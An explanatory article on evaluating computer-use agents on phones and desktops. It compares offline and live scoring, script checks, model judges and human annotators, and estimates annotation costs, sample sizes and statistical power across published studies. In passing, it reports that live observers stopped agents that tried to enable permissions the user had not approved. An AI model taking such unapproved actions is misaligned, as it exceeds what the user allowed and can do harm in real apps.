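# Human annotation in end-to-end evaluation of computer-use agents: cost, sample sizes and statistical power

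## What is end-to-end evaluation of a computer-use agent, and who decides whether it succeeded?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone or computer by operating its screen. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and an image of the screen, then chooses an action such as tapping, swiping or typing. After each action it receives an image of the resulting screen and chooses again, until it stops or reaches its step limit. Companies now sell such agents for office work. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), for example, mentions filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar.

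End-to-end evaluation measures how well a computer-use agent performs by letting it act freely on a device and judging whether it accomplished the whole task. A program can judge some tasks, but many others need a human judge. When people do the judging, the number of tasks in a study depends on how much of their time the researchers can pay for.

### One phone task, from instruction to verdict

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes 116 phone tasks that Google researchers built to test agents. One task is to send a text message. The phone is an emulator, a program that reproduces a Google Pixel 6 running Android 13 on an ordinary computer. Before the attempt, the test software sets the phone's clock to a fixed moment in October 2023, deletes its text messages, and picks a phone number and a message at random. It then instructs the agent to send that message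 to that number with the Simple SMS Messenger app.

At each step the agent receives a screenshot and a list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on the screen, and it returns one action. In a successful attempt, the agent might open the app, tap the button for a new conversation, enter the number, type the message, tap "send" and report that it has finished. An agent that keeps moving through menus without finishing the task reaches a step limit, usually twice the number of steps a person needed. The record of the attempt, including the screens, the actions and the final state of the phone, is called a trajectory.

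A short script determines whether the attempt succeeded. It searches the phone's message database for a message with the right number and text. If the message is there, the attempt counts as a success, however many wrong steps the agent took. The software then empties the database again for the next attempt.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Two runs of the same agent at the same task can end differently because the model's choices vary and real apps can freeze or show unexpected pop-ups. The success rate is the share of tasks judged accomplished. On AndroidWorld, the best agent of 2024 reached 30.6%, and two software engineers who tried the tasks on the emulator reached 80.0%.

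Desktop tests work in much the same way, with a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) in place of the emulated phone. In the OSWorld benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page, agents click, type, scroll and drag in real operating systems, and checks of the end state determine success. Agents have become very good at its short tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark. The same model fully completed 20.6% of the paper's 108 new tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

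Studies differ in what they count. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on those long tasks when the researchers gave credit for partial progress. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial-credit score, on the subset of tasks that need no internet access. Neither figure is a success rate in the sense used here. Studies also differ in whether success requires the agent to stop when it has finished. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, counts a run as successful only if the agent also declares the task complete. In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (2024), Bishop, Li and colleagues reported that one of their agents accomplished 45.9% of the tasks, but only 41.5% if it also had to stop without taking extra steps.

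### Why comparison with a recording misleads

A cheaper method, offline scoring, doesn't require a running phone. Researchers first record a person doing the task. They then give the agent the instruction and one screen from the recording, ask for the next action, and compare the answer with what the person did. The agent's step accuracy is the share of steps that match.

The comparison needs some tolerance because two taps meant for the same target rarely land on the same pixel. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) counted two taps as the same if they were within 14% of the screen's extent of each other, or if both fell within the same screen element, whose bounds were generously enlarged. Two scrolls matched if both were vertical or both were horizontal. The paper offers offline scoring as a cheaper, reproducible but less accurate substitute for watching an agent in real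 time, which it says takes constant attention and is prone to error.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from mistakes that accumulate on a live device. They don't accumulate in an offline test because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, the agent sees the correct next screen whatever it has just done. If an agent types the phone number into the message field on a live phone, it has to notice and correct the error, or everything after it goes wrong. Offline, the next screenshot shows the number in the right field, and the agent has lost only one step out of six or seven. On a live phone, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time and never recovered from an error would finish a nine-step task in only about 39% of its attempts.

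Agents sometimes recover from mistakes, so no fixed formula converts step accuracy into a success rate. Offline scoring can even underestimate success. If a task passes offline only when every step matches, one deviation fails it, while on a live phone the agent could have gone back and tried again. *UItron* (2025) compared the two methods on popular Chinese apps and found that the same models consistently scored higher online.

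Offline scoring also penalizes agents for taking a valid route that the recording does not contain. For example, many apps have their own back button in addition to the phone's. Both usually lead to the same place, but they are at different points on the screen, so an agent that presses one where the demonstrator pressed the other is marked wrong. In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles and colleagues found that success rates from human judges were typically higher than the automatic count of perfectly matched tasks. A theorem in *GUI-Libra* (2026) formalizes the problem. The offline score depends on the demonstrator's screens and credits only one action on each, whereas online success depends on the screens the agent's own actions lead to and on its choosing any action that works there.

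Researchers still use offline scoring for some apps because live ones are hard to control. Accounts and content change, and logins interfere with testing. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, gives these reasons. It reduces the problem of accepting only one route by recording several people's routes for each task and merging them into a graph. An agent passes if its actions follow the graph to the end, but it still fails if it takes a valid route that none of the demonstrators took.

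Meta's *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares offline and end-to-end scores for a group of phone agents. In the end-to-end tests, people watched the agents work in real apps and judged whether they succeeded. Two of Meta's own agents, built on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had identical step accuracy, 70.7%. The smaller model's success rate was 44.3% and the larger model's was 42.1%. The difference is about seven goals out of 309, which chance could easily produce, so this pair alone proves little.

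In the same data, Meta's 1-billion-parameter agent matched the demonstrators at 67.6% of steps, while Qwen2.5VL, a general-purpose model that Meta had not trained for the purpose, matched them at only 49.2%. Yet Qwen2.5VL succeeded at 39.2% of the goals and Meta's agent at 35.0%. A likely explanation is that Meta trained its agents on demonstrations collected in the same way as the test recordings, so they learned the demonstrators' habits as well as how to finish tasks. Matching those habits raises an agent's offline score directly, while being able to finish tasks raises it only indirectly.

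Across all the agents, the ranking by step accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by human verdicts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ties aside, the two rankings agree on about six of every seven pairs of agents. That may be good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one. It is less useful to a developer checking whether this month's version beats last month's, because a rough measure is most likely to misorder closely matched agents.

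### Annotators, scripts and model judges

Once the agent acts freely, someone or something has to judge the result. The most general option is an annotator, a person who decides whether the trajectory accomplished the task. Annotators can judge almost any app and any goal that a person can understand. Bishop and colleagues used them because their agents could reach a goal by many different paths, which made automatic checking difficult. For the *DigiData* tests, Sun and colleagues had workers prepare each app, watch the agent and judge its success using written criteria. Annotators are expensive, however, and Bishop and colleagues state that this cost kept the number of tasks in their study modest.

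A script check, like the one for the text message, costs almost nothing per run and gives the same answer every time. But it needs access to the app's internal state, which severely restricts the choice of apps. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues used only apps that require no login and can store their data on the phone, most of them open-source. A commercial shopping or messaging service keeps much of its data on the company's servers, which outside researchers cannot access. Even with access, a script would have little to check for some goals. For example, one of Meta's test goals was to open the toys category in the shopping app Wish and sort it by "latest", and the evidence of success is mostly what appears on the screen.

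Researchers can get around the access problem by building the apps themselves. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) made 15 realistic phone apps for *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They argue that a sound benchmark should check success against internal state as far as possible, and they mark down Meta's own earlier *DigiData* benchmark for lacking such access. *OSWORLD 2.0* likewise hosts 31 imitation websites, including an email service and a bank. In both cases the agent works in a replica, which has to be close enough to the real apps or websites for the results to apply to them.

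Scripts also take work on every task. Each *OSWORLD 2.0* task has about 27 separate checks on average. Two people independently complete each task to see whether the checks are fair, and several agents then attempt it so that the designers can find solutions they had not foreseen. This care is needed because a rigid script can reject a valid but unexpected solution, as *MAPLE* (2026) notes of AndroidWorld. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) judged 15.3% of 150 failure verdicts from five automatically scored benchmarks to be wrong.

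For commercial apps and open-ended goals, therefore, either people or a model judge usually decides whether the agent succeeded. A model judge is an AI model that reads the trajectory and returns a verdict of success or failure. Sun and colleagues used a judge that worked in two stages. First, a model wrote a short description of each step, covering the screen before the action, the action and the screen after it. Then a model used all these descriptions and the first and last states of the phone to decide whether the agent had reached the goal. With GPT-4o as the judge, the verdicts agreed with those of people for 89% of a test set of trajectories. The resulting ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.72 for a ranking based on step accuracy.

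A model judge can give the verdict in place of a person, but someone must still prepare the phone for some goals. For the automated version of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues had to drop every goal that needed manual preparation, a login or location data, or that risked harmful side effects, which left roughly half of the goals. Studies can also combine methods. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, scripts do most of the scoring, and models judge only things such as whether an edited image looks as requested or an email suits its context. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

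### What chance does to a success rate

Whoever judges success, the result is a count of successes on a limited number of tasks, and that count depends partly on luck. If you flip a fair coin 100 times, the most likely result is 50 heads, but 46 or 55 would not be surprising. The typical distance from the true value is about 5 heads, or 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this distance the standard error.

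Someone who counts 54 heads in 100 flips, without knowing the coin is fair, should report a range of roughly 44% to 64%, which is two standard errors either side of 54%. This is called a 95% confidence interval because, if many people repeated the experiment and each built a range this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

Comparing two agents is like comparing two coins. If two fair coins are flipped 100 times each, their counts of heads will differ by 14 or more only about once in twenty experiments. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so the threshold here is about 14 heads. If the second coin is instead weighted to land heads 60% of the time, it will land heads 10 more times than the first on average, but the difference will reach the threshold in only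 about three experiments out of ten. That probability, 30%, is the power of the experiment. In the other seven, the result will be "no significant difference", and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the coins are alike.

An agent's chance of success varies by task. It may complete one task nearly every time and another almost never. Repeated runs on the same tasks therefore show how consistent the agent is on them, but much less about how it would do on others. Tasks in the same app also share menus and screens, so an agent that cannot use the app's date picker will fail several of them together, and 100 such tasks provide less information than 100 independent tasks. D'Oro and colleagues show in simulations that confidence intervals that ignore this are much too narrow. They also criticize studies of computer-use agents for often reporting a single success rate with no interval.

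## What does human judging involve, and what does it cost?

Annotators can watch the agent as it works or look through screenshots afterwards. Meta's DigiData-Bench, from the *DigiData* paper, uses live observers, while Bishop and colleagues at Google used screenshots.

### Watching the agent live

DigiData-Bench has 309 goals in 37 Android apps, and Sun and colleagues wrote instructions for workers to follow for each goal. If the goal is to delete an item, for example, the worker first makes sure that the item exists. The instructions also cover how to reset the app where necessary, so that every agent starts from the same point.

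The worker then starts the agent and watches it. The apps are real, so the agent could place an order or send a message by mistake. The worker follows strict rules about what the agent may do and stops it if it tries anything unsafe. Workers stopped the agent in 0.5% of trajectories, mostly because it was enabling a permission that the user had not approved.

A run ends when the agent declares that it has finished, takes an unsafe or invalid action, or runs out of steps. The worker then decides whether the agent achieved the goal, using written notes on what counts as success for that goal. Sun and colleagues added the notes because even careful workers sometimes find the answer unclear. They report human verdicts for six agents on all the goals, a total of 1,854 attended runs, not counting any repeats.

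### Judging from screenshots

In the Google study, Bishop and colleagues ran the agents on emulated phones and showed annotators the results later. For each run, the annotator saw the goal and a screenshot of every step, with the agent's action drawn on top. On a one-page form, the annotator recorded whether the agent had completed the task, regardless of when it stopped, and whether it had stopped at the right time, stopped too early, taken extra steps before stopping or never stopped.

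The rest of the form had one to seven yes-or-no questions about parts of the task. One task was to empty the shopping cart on walmart.com, add a USB cable and select checkout. Its seven questions covered opening Chrome, reaching the site, reaching the cart, clearing it if necessary, searching for the cable, adding something to the cart and selecting checkout. Someone had to write questions for every task, but the same ones were used for all the agents.

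Live judging takes more of a worker's time than judging from screenshots, because the worker has to wait while the agent's model chooses each action. If that takes ten seconds per step, a 15-step run occupies the worker for two and a half minutes before any judging begins. Each worker also needs a device, the agent can run only when someone is on duty, and a second opinion requires a second observer or a recording. With screenshots, the agent can run overnight on many emulators at once, annotators can skim uneventful steps, and several people can judge the same run.

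Without a live worker, a person or program still has to prepare the app. Nobody is there to stop an unsafe action, so the researchers must choose harmless tasks or isolate the device. Screenshots can also leave the outcome unclear. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge 1,302 trajectories of web agents from screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning. The experts could inspect the website itself when the screenshots were not enough.

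### Training, second opinions and disagreements

Annotators need some training before their verdicts count. Bishop and colleagues gave theirs written instructions and written feedback. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave annotators hired through the company Browserbase ten practice trajectories with reference answers before they judged the 106 trajectories in the study. Ten practice trajectories add a tenth to the work of someone who then judges 100.

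Most of the extra cost comes from having several people judge the same trajectory. Rosset and colleagues used two annotators per trajectory and a third to break ties. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, did much the same when they tested six web agents on 300 tasks on live websites. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students judge 931 phone trajectories, with two to four students on each. Students who disagreed discussed the trajectory until they agreed on a verdict. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each trajectory, and any disagreement went to two senior reviewers, who examined the trajectory together.

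A tie-breaker adds fairly little to the cost because a third person is needed only when the first two disagree. Rosset and colleagues' pairs disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 trajectories, so sending those to a third person would add about a tenth to the number of verdicts. Lù and colleagues saved more by having one person judge most of their trajectories. A second person judged only one agent's runs on one of their five benchmarks, to measure how often people agreed.

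Software can save some of this time. The students in Wang and colleagues' study could play each run as a video, then step through it with the screens before and after each action side by side. For *OSReward*, a program discarded runs that had frozen, lost their network connection or met a website's bot defenses before anyone judged them.

### What a set of verdicts costs

The cost of the verdicts is a product of six numbers:

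cost = agents × tasks × runs per task × annotators per trajectory × hours per verdict × hourly wage

Bishop and colleagues compared three methods of prompting a model, each with and without their technique of having the model describe its own progress and mistakes. Running each of these six agents once on 135 tasks gives 810 trajectories. They do not report how many annotators judged each trajectory or how long a verdict took. Assuming two annotators per trajectory and five minutes per verdict, the judging would have taken 135 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would have cost $2,700, or $3.33 per trajectory.

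Published judging times that could replace the five-minute figure are hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an average of 68 minutes per case, after two hours of training, but its experts were doing a different job. They compared pairs of plans and programs for evaluating an agent, with access to the agent's source code and records of its runs. If each of the three experts judged all 40 cases, they spent 136 hours in total.

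The time people need to do the tasks themselves is a better guide. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering phones and desktops, reports that people take an average of 201 seconds per task, compared with a median of 112 seconds for the original OSWorld. Annotators don't have to wait for apps to load, and the runs in Bishop and colleagues' study were short, so two minutes per run may sometimes be enough. That would cut the 135 hours to 54.

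Quick judging can miss errors. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators described a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator's first instinct was to trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. Catching such errors means going back through the screenshots and comparing prices. At ten minutes per verdict, the total would be 270 hours.

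Information about pay is equally limited. Bishop and colleagues state that their annotators received fair pay, and Rosset and colleagues state that theirs earned more than the local minimum wage. The graduate students in Wang and colleagues' study received no extra pay because the judging was part of their funded research, but it still took time they could have spent on other research. If experts are paid $60 an hour, the verdicts in the 810-trajectory example cost $8,100.

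The same five-minute assumption gives a rough idea of the work behind other studies:

| Study | Trajectories | Annotators per trajectory | Verdicts | Hours at 5 minutes per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | 810 | 2 (assumed) | 1,620 | 135 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,854 | 1 | 1,854 | 155 |
| Xue and colleagues | 1,800 | at least 2 | at least 3,600 | at least 300 |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 | 1, or 2 for one subset | more than 1,302 | more than 109 |
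| Wang and colleagues | 931 | 2 to 4 | 1,862 to 3,724 | 155 to 310 |
| Rosset and colleagues, hired annotators | 106 | 2, plus tie-breaks | at least 212 | at least 18 |

These hours exclude training the judges and writing instructions. For Sun and colleagues, they also exclude preparing the apps and waiting for the agents, which could easily take longer than the judging.

People also need to check tasks on live websites. Before running any agents, Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and found that 47% either no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

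### What else a limited budget removes

Running every task twice would double the 135 hours to 270, so repeated runs are easy to give up. Sun and colleagues put one of their agents through the human evaluation three times to see how much its score varied.

A limited budget also makes it harder to find out why agents fail. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether the model understood, at each step, what it had just done, whether it had made a mistake and whether the task was complete. Annotators received an hour of training to fill in a separate form, which had up to eight questions about each step. Five randomly chosen tasks came to 27 steps in total. At that rate, a trajectory needs about 40 answers, compared with three to nine on the ordinary form, and all 810 trajectories would have needed roughly 35,000.

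The researchers called the analysis costly and limited it to 40 of the 135 tasks and one of the six agents. When there was an uncorrected mistake on those tasks, the model correctly described it only about 26% of the time. This is an important weakness, but the study didn't measure it for the other five agents. Because of the effort involved, the researchers also sorted failures by cause for only two agents, on the same 40 tasks. Cost also kept them from trying other prompting methods.

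Their comparison between the model and people was smaller still. Five volunteers with expertise in Android programming read the same text descriptions of the screens as the model and answered the same questions, for five tasks. Bishop and colleagues do not explain why they used only five. The model was right about whether the task was complete at 26 of 27 steps (96.3%) and the volunteers at 21 (77.8%), a difference of only five steps.

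Other studies have also limited human labeling. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators judged 272 desktop trajectories but labeled only 346 individual actions, concentrating on those critical to the outcome. Rosset and colleagues say they kept their human-labeled datasets small because expert annotation is expensive.

### Why longer tasks cost more

All these estimates assume short tasks. The median *OSWORLD 2.0* task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. Judging doesn't necessarily take 48 times as long, since the annotator only has to check the work, but there is far more to check. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single requests to act on the computer) per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

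If judging a run of 30 calls takes five minutes, and judging time grows in proportion to the number of calls, a run of 318 calls takes 53 minutes. Two annotators judging six agents on all 108 tasks would then need about 1,145 hours in total, more than eight times the 135 hours needed for the 135 tasks in the phone example. In 135 hours, they could judge the six agents on only about 13 of the 108 tasks.

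Annotators could save time by inspecting only the finished work. An *OSWORLD 2.0* task has roughly 27 checks, so at one minute per check a person would need about 27 minutes per task, and the total would fall to about 590 hours. But the annotator might miss harm done along the way, such as a message the agent sent to the wrong person. Workers who judge live can't take this shortcut, because they have to stay until the agent finishes.

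### The alternatives: scripts and model judges

Suppose a script to check a short phone task takes four hours to write and test, and no labor after that. Two annotators who each spend five minutes on a run use ten minutes of labor, so the script saves labor only after 24 runs, or four rounds of evaluation with six agents running the task once per round. A team planning a single comparison would do better to hire annotators, while a script is worth writing for a benchmark that many teams will use for years.

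Human judging and programmed checks both take more time when tasks are long. Two people did every task in *OSWORLD 2.0* from beginning to end during quality control. This step alone took around 350 hours if the average task takes about as long as the median one, and the team also had to write the tasks, build the imitation websites and program nearly 3,000 checks. Judging by hand at 53 minutes per verdict would take 1,145 hours every time someone tested six agents. Even at 20 hours per task, building and checking the whole set would take 2,160 hours, less than two such rounds of judging.

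Even when scripts do the scoring, people still have to check whether the verdicts are right. Dong and colleagues audited 150 failure verdicts and had two groups of people independently review 104 of the trajectories. The *CUARewardBench* annotators judged OSWorld trajectories by hand, even though OSWorld has scripts, because the researchers wanted more reliable verdicts.

Running the agent also costs money. To match the $3.33 assumed for two human verdicts, the agent would have to cost 11 cents per call on a run of 30 calls, or 33 cents per call on a ten-step phone task. Judging is therefore probably the larger expense with a cheap model. Running an expensive model on long tasks can cost more than judging, since each call may include a growing history of earlier steps. The cost also depends heavily on how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) the model uses. On *OSWORLD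 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used less than a fifth as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

The model judge that Rosset and colleagues built makes about 65 calls to a model for a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots. At an assumed one cent per call, this costs about 65 cents, or about a fifth of the price of two human verdicts. An expert spent three weeks and 32 rounds of experiments designing the judge, and the researchers needed human verdicts on 246 trajectories to test it.

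## How many tasks do studies evaluate on?

Studies in which people judge phone or web agents have used between about 60 and 600 tasks. Bishop and colleagues used 135, near the lower end. They picked 35 tasks at random from PixelHelp, an older collection of phone instructions, and 50 from Android in the Wild, leaving out any that were no longer possible. They collected another 50 with the help of annotators. The tasks cover 48 apps and websites, but each collection has so few that one more success on PixelHelp raises an agent's score there by almost three percentage points.

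*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a random 120 of about 1,400 available Android in the Wild test tasks, because people had to judge the results. Three agents attempted each task, and people also judged the original human demonstrations, which makes about 480 trajectories. The study's main aim was to measure how often model judges agree with people, and all of these trajectories count towards that. A comparison between two of the agents uses only the 120 tasks.

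The same paper includes two smaller tests of agents retrained with the help of a model judge. On 52 iPhone tasks, retraining raised the number of successes from 8 to 14, a relative improvement of 75%. The iPhone emulator limited this experiment because it was slow and ran only on Apple computers, so the researchers ran a similar one on Android with 96 test tasks. There, retraining raised a different agent's successes from 15 to an average of 26 over three training runs.

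*DigiRL* (2024), a study of phone agents that learn by trial and error, also used 96 test tasks in each of two categories, general and shopping. It took the first 96 tasks on each list instead of choosing them at random. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the attempts, so using more tasks would not have required more annotators.

### Larger human-judged studies

In *ClickAgent*, Hoscilowicz, Maj and colleagues (2024) judged many more tasks than this by hand because they considered automatic methods too imprecise. They tested a phone agent on 432 general and 154 shopping tasks from Android in the Wild and ran every experiment three times, so one configuration of the agent required 1,758 attempts. At the reported average of about a minute per task, the attempts alone would take 29 hours.

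*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built to replace human judging, which the researchers consider too expensive to use on a large scale. It has 496 tasks in 57 apps; 102 of the tasks come from Android in the Wild and 394 are new. For each task, annotators marked what must appear on the screen during the task or at the end, and a program checks whether it appeared in the agent's run. To test the program, the researchers still needed people to judge nearly 2,000 runs by four agents.

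Those runs are less informative about the agents than one would expect from the number of runs, because the agents failed almost every task. According to the human verdicts, the agents Auto-UI and CoCo-Agent completed 9 and 10 tasks respectively, so their results can differ on at most 19 tasks. Both agents failed all the others, so those tasks give no indication of which agent is better.

Dividing a large sample into groups causes a similar problem. Sun and colleagues used 309 goals and reported separate results for apps in the training data, other apps of the same kinds, and new kinds of app. Judging by their percentages, these groups had 206, 54 and 49 goals. On the new kinds of app, Meta's 3-billion-parameter agent scored 20.4% (10 goals) and its 1-billion-parameter agent scored 18.4% (9 goals).

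Xue and colleagues had people judge web agents' runs on the 300 tasks of their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied mostly on scripts and model judges, but also had one person judge three agents on 60 difficult Amazon shopping tasks. One task was to recommend three wireless printers under $150 that met two technical requirements.

| Year | Study | Tasks | Runs per task | Source of verdict | Interval or test |
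|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pan and colleagues, main Android test | 120 | 1 | People | None |
| 2024 | Bishop and colleagues | 135 | 1 | People | Significance tests |
| 2024 | *DigiRL* | 96 in each of two categories | 2 or 3 for the agents trained in the study | Model judge | Spread across repeats |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, LlamaTouch | 496 | 1 | People, and a program | None |
| 2024 | Hoscilowicz and colleagues | 586 | 3 | People | None |
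| 2025 | Sun and colleagues | 309 | 1, or 3 for one agent | People | Spread across repeats for one agent |
| 2026 | Lobo and colleagues, human-judged part | 60 | 1 | One person | None |

### Did ClickAgent's rivals attempt the same tasks?

ClickAgent has the largest sample in the table, but a comparison also depends on the other agents' results. Hoscilowicz and colleagues report that ClickAgent succeeded at 72.5% of the general tasks and 75.8% of the shopping tasks. CogAgent, the best of three rivals, scored 25.0% and 42.6%. Hoscilowicz and colleagues do not say whether they ran the rivals themselves or took the scores from earlier work.

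At least some of the scores appear to come from other tasks. One rival, AppAgent, scored 13.5% on shopping, which doesn't match any whole number of successes on 154 tasks, whether the agent ran once or three times. It does match 13 successes out of 96, and five of the six rival scores correspond to a whole number out of 96.

*DigiRL* had tested the same three rivals on sets of 96 tasks a few months earlier. It reports the same 25.0% for CogAgent on general tasks and the same 12.5% for Auto-UI, although Auto-UI's score was on the training tasks. The shopping scores in the two papers differ, so the exact source of the matching scores is unclear.

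Another problem is that the paper's overall scores give shopping tasks about three quarters of the weight for the three rivals but only about 30% for ClickAgent. With ClickAgent's weights, CogAgent's overall score would be about 30% instead of the published 38.3%. The rivals may have attempted a different mix of tasks, or someone may have swapped the weights by mistake.

Conditions may have differed as well. ClickAgent's main scores come from a real phone that kept data from earlier visits to websites, so fewer pop-ups got in the way. On an emulator with that data cleared before each attempt, its shopping score was 69.9%. In a June 2024 experiment, the *DigiRL* researchers froze one of their agents, and its performance declined within days as websites and apps changed.

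None of this is likely to account for a lead of more than 30 points, so ClickAgent was probably the better agent. But the size of its lead is uncertain. Its rivals had apparently attempted fewer tasks, and different ones, and judging 586 tasks by hand couldn't correct for that.

### Is it enough to match other studies?

Bishop and colleagues say they used a modest number of tasks because of the cost of annotators, but they argue that the number is in line with other recent work that tests agents on live devices.

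This is a fair description of phone studies in mid-2024. Pan and colleagues used 120 tasks, AndroidWorld has 116, and *DigiRL* used 96 per category. But benchmarks for other devices were already larger. WebArena, which tests web agents on imitation websites, had 812 tasks in 2023, and OSWorld had 369 desktop tasks in 2024. By October 2024, LlamaTouch and ClickAgent had tested phone agents on about four times as many tasks as Bishop and colleagues did.

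Even if other studies also used 135 tasks, that would not show that 135 are enough. If annotators are expensive for everyone, samples will usually be small because they reflect how many tasks research groups can afford, which may be well below what their conclusions require.

The other studies also had different aims. Pan and colleagues chose 120 tasks mainly to evaluate judges. *DigiRL* reported a success rate of 71.9% on general test tasks, compared with 25.0% for CogAgent, and 96 tasks are more than enough to show a difference of about 47 points. A study that expects a gain of five or ten points can't use that result to justify a similar sample size.

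Bishop and colleagues tested a technique in which the model describes its own progress and mistakes. On 135 tasks, it added 24 successes to the first of their three prompting methods, 19 to the second and 11 to the third. To check whether luck could explain these gains, they used a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the results with and without the technique on randomly chosen tasks and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears. This happened 0.02%, 0.4% and 7.8% of the time, respectively, so the first two gains were statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but the third was not.

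The researchers also point out that their technique helped with all three methods. That is useful evidence, but weaker than three separate studies would provide, because all the comparisons use the same 135 tasks. If those tasks suit the technique unusually well, all three results will be too favorable.

### Have script checks led to larger samples?

Most well-known benchmarks that are scored by scripts don't have many more tasks than those scored by people, which suggests that the cost of human verdicts isn't the main limit on the number of tasks. The table shows how many tasks some public benchmarks contain, including MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks from 2025.

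| Year | Benchmark | Tasks | Where the agent works | Main source of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | WebArena | 812 | Imitation websites | Scripts |
| 2024 | AndroidWorld | 116 | Emulated phone | Scripts |
| 2024 | OSWorld | 369 | Virtual desktop | Scripts |
| 2025 | Online-Mind2Web | 300 | Live websites | People or a model judge |
| 2025 | MobileWorld | 201 | Emulated phone | Scripts |
| 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Virtual desktop | Scripts |

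The five script-checked benchmarks have a median of 201 tasks, while the seven human-judged samples, including Online-Mind2Web but not *DigiRL*, have a median of 300. Twelve hand-picked examples can't establish a general rule, but they give no sign that scripts lead to larger samples.

One reason is that someone has to create every task and its check. For LlamaTouch, six of the researchers recorded a correct run of each task and then marked a total of 1,379 states that the checking program should look for. This work grows with the number of tasks, as human judging does, but the researchers do it only once.

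The benefit therefore goes mainly to teams that use a benchmark someone else has built. Lobo and colleagues tested their agent on 630 WebArena tasks, more than ten times as many as their annotator judged, because the tasks and scripts already existed. They still had to leave out 182 of the 812 tasks, which were all the tasks on one website and those that agents consistently failed because of faults in a website or a script.

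Each extra task also adds the cost of running the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. The ten most accurate cost between $171 and $1,610 each, or $0.57 to $5.37 per task. The two human verdicts in the earlier cost example, at $3.33 per trajectory, fall within that range. Doubling the number of tasks would double the cost of running the agent, even if the verdicts were free. The cheapest of the ten evaluations had the highest success rate, 42.3%, and the most expensive reached 39.3%.

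Teams also have a reason not to add tasks to a benchmark already in use, because their scores would no longer be directly comparable with published ones. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) replaced Online-Mind2Web's human judges with a model judge and processed up to 60 tasks at once, but kept the same 300 tasks. The benchmark's leaderboard has 22 evaluations and covers many more agents than the six in Xue and colleagues' original study, but each score is still based on 300 tasks.

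### How often do studies report their uncertainty?

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to extract facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers. The paper names five influential agent benchmarks that reported success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. WebArena and OSWorld appear in the table above. The five are only examples, so they don't show what share of all benchmarks omit this information.

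The researchers attribute the habit to cost, since each task can involve a long run, a complex test environment and paid access to a model. Cost is a good explanation for small samples and the lack of repeated runs, but not for a missing confidence interval, which a computer can calculate in seconds from existing verdicts. Zhang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their own benchmark by repeatedly drawing random samples from its 100 genes and recalculating the score each time. They also cite two better examples. BrowserGym, a collection of web-agent benchmarks, reports the uncertainty of its success rates, and τ-bench measures whether an agent succeeds at the same task several times in a row.

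Among the seven studies in the first table, only Bishop and colleagues tested whether a difference between human-judged success rates could be due to chance. Three others report a measure of spread, but only across repeated training or evaluation runs on the same tasks. Sun and colleagues evaluated one agent three times and found that its success rate had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, or about one goal. They conclude that their metric has relatively low measurement error, which is true only as long as the goals stay the same.

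Very few repeats can also make results look more stable than they are. *DigiRL* reports one success rate of 63.5% with a standard deviation of 0.0 because its two repeats happened to give the same result. Hoscilowicz and colleagues state that their three runs showed no significant deviation, but they publish only the average, so readers can't check this.

Lobo and colleagues report confidence intervals for the 630 WebArena tasks and a significance test comparing their agent with its strongest rival, but they give only success rates for the 60 human-judged tasks. On WebArena, their agent succeeded at 53% of tasks (95% confidence interval 49% to 56%) and the rival at 46% (43% to 50%). On the human-judged tasks, their agent succeeded at 56.7%, the same rival at 55.0% and a simpler agent at 40.0%.

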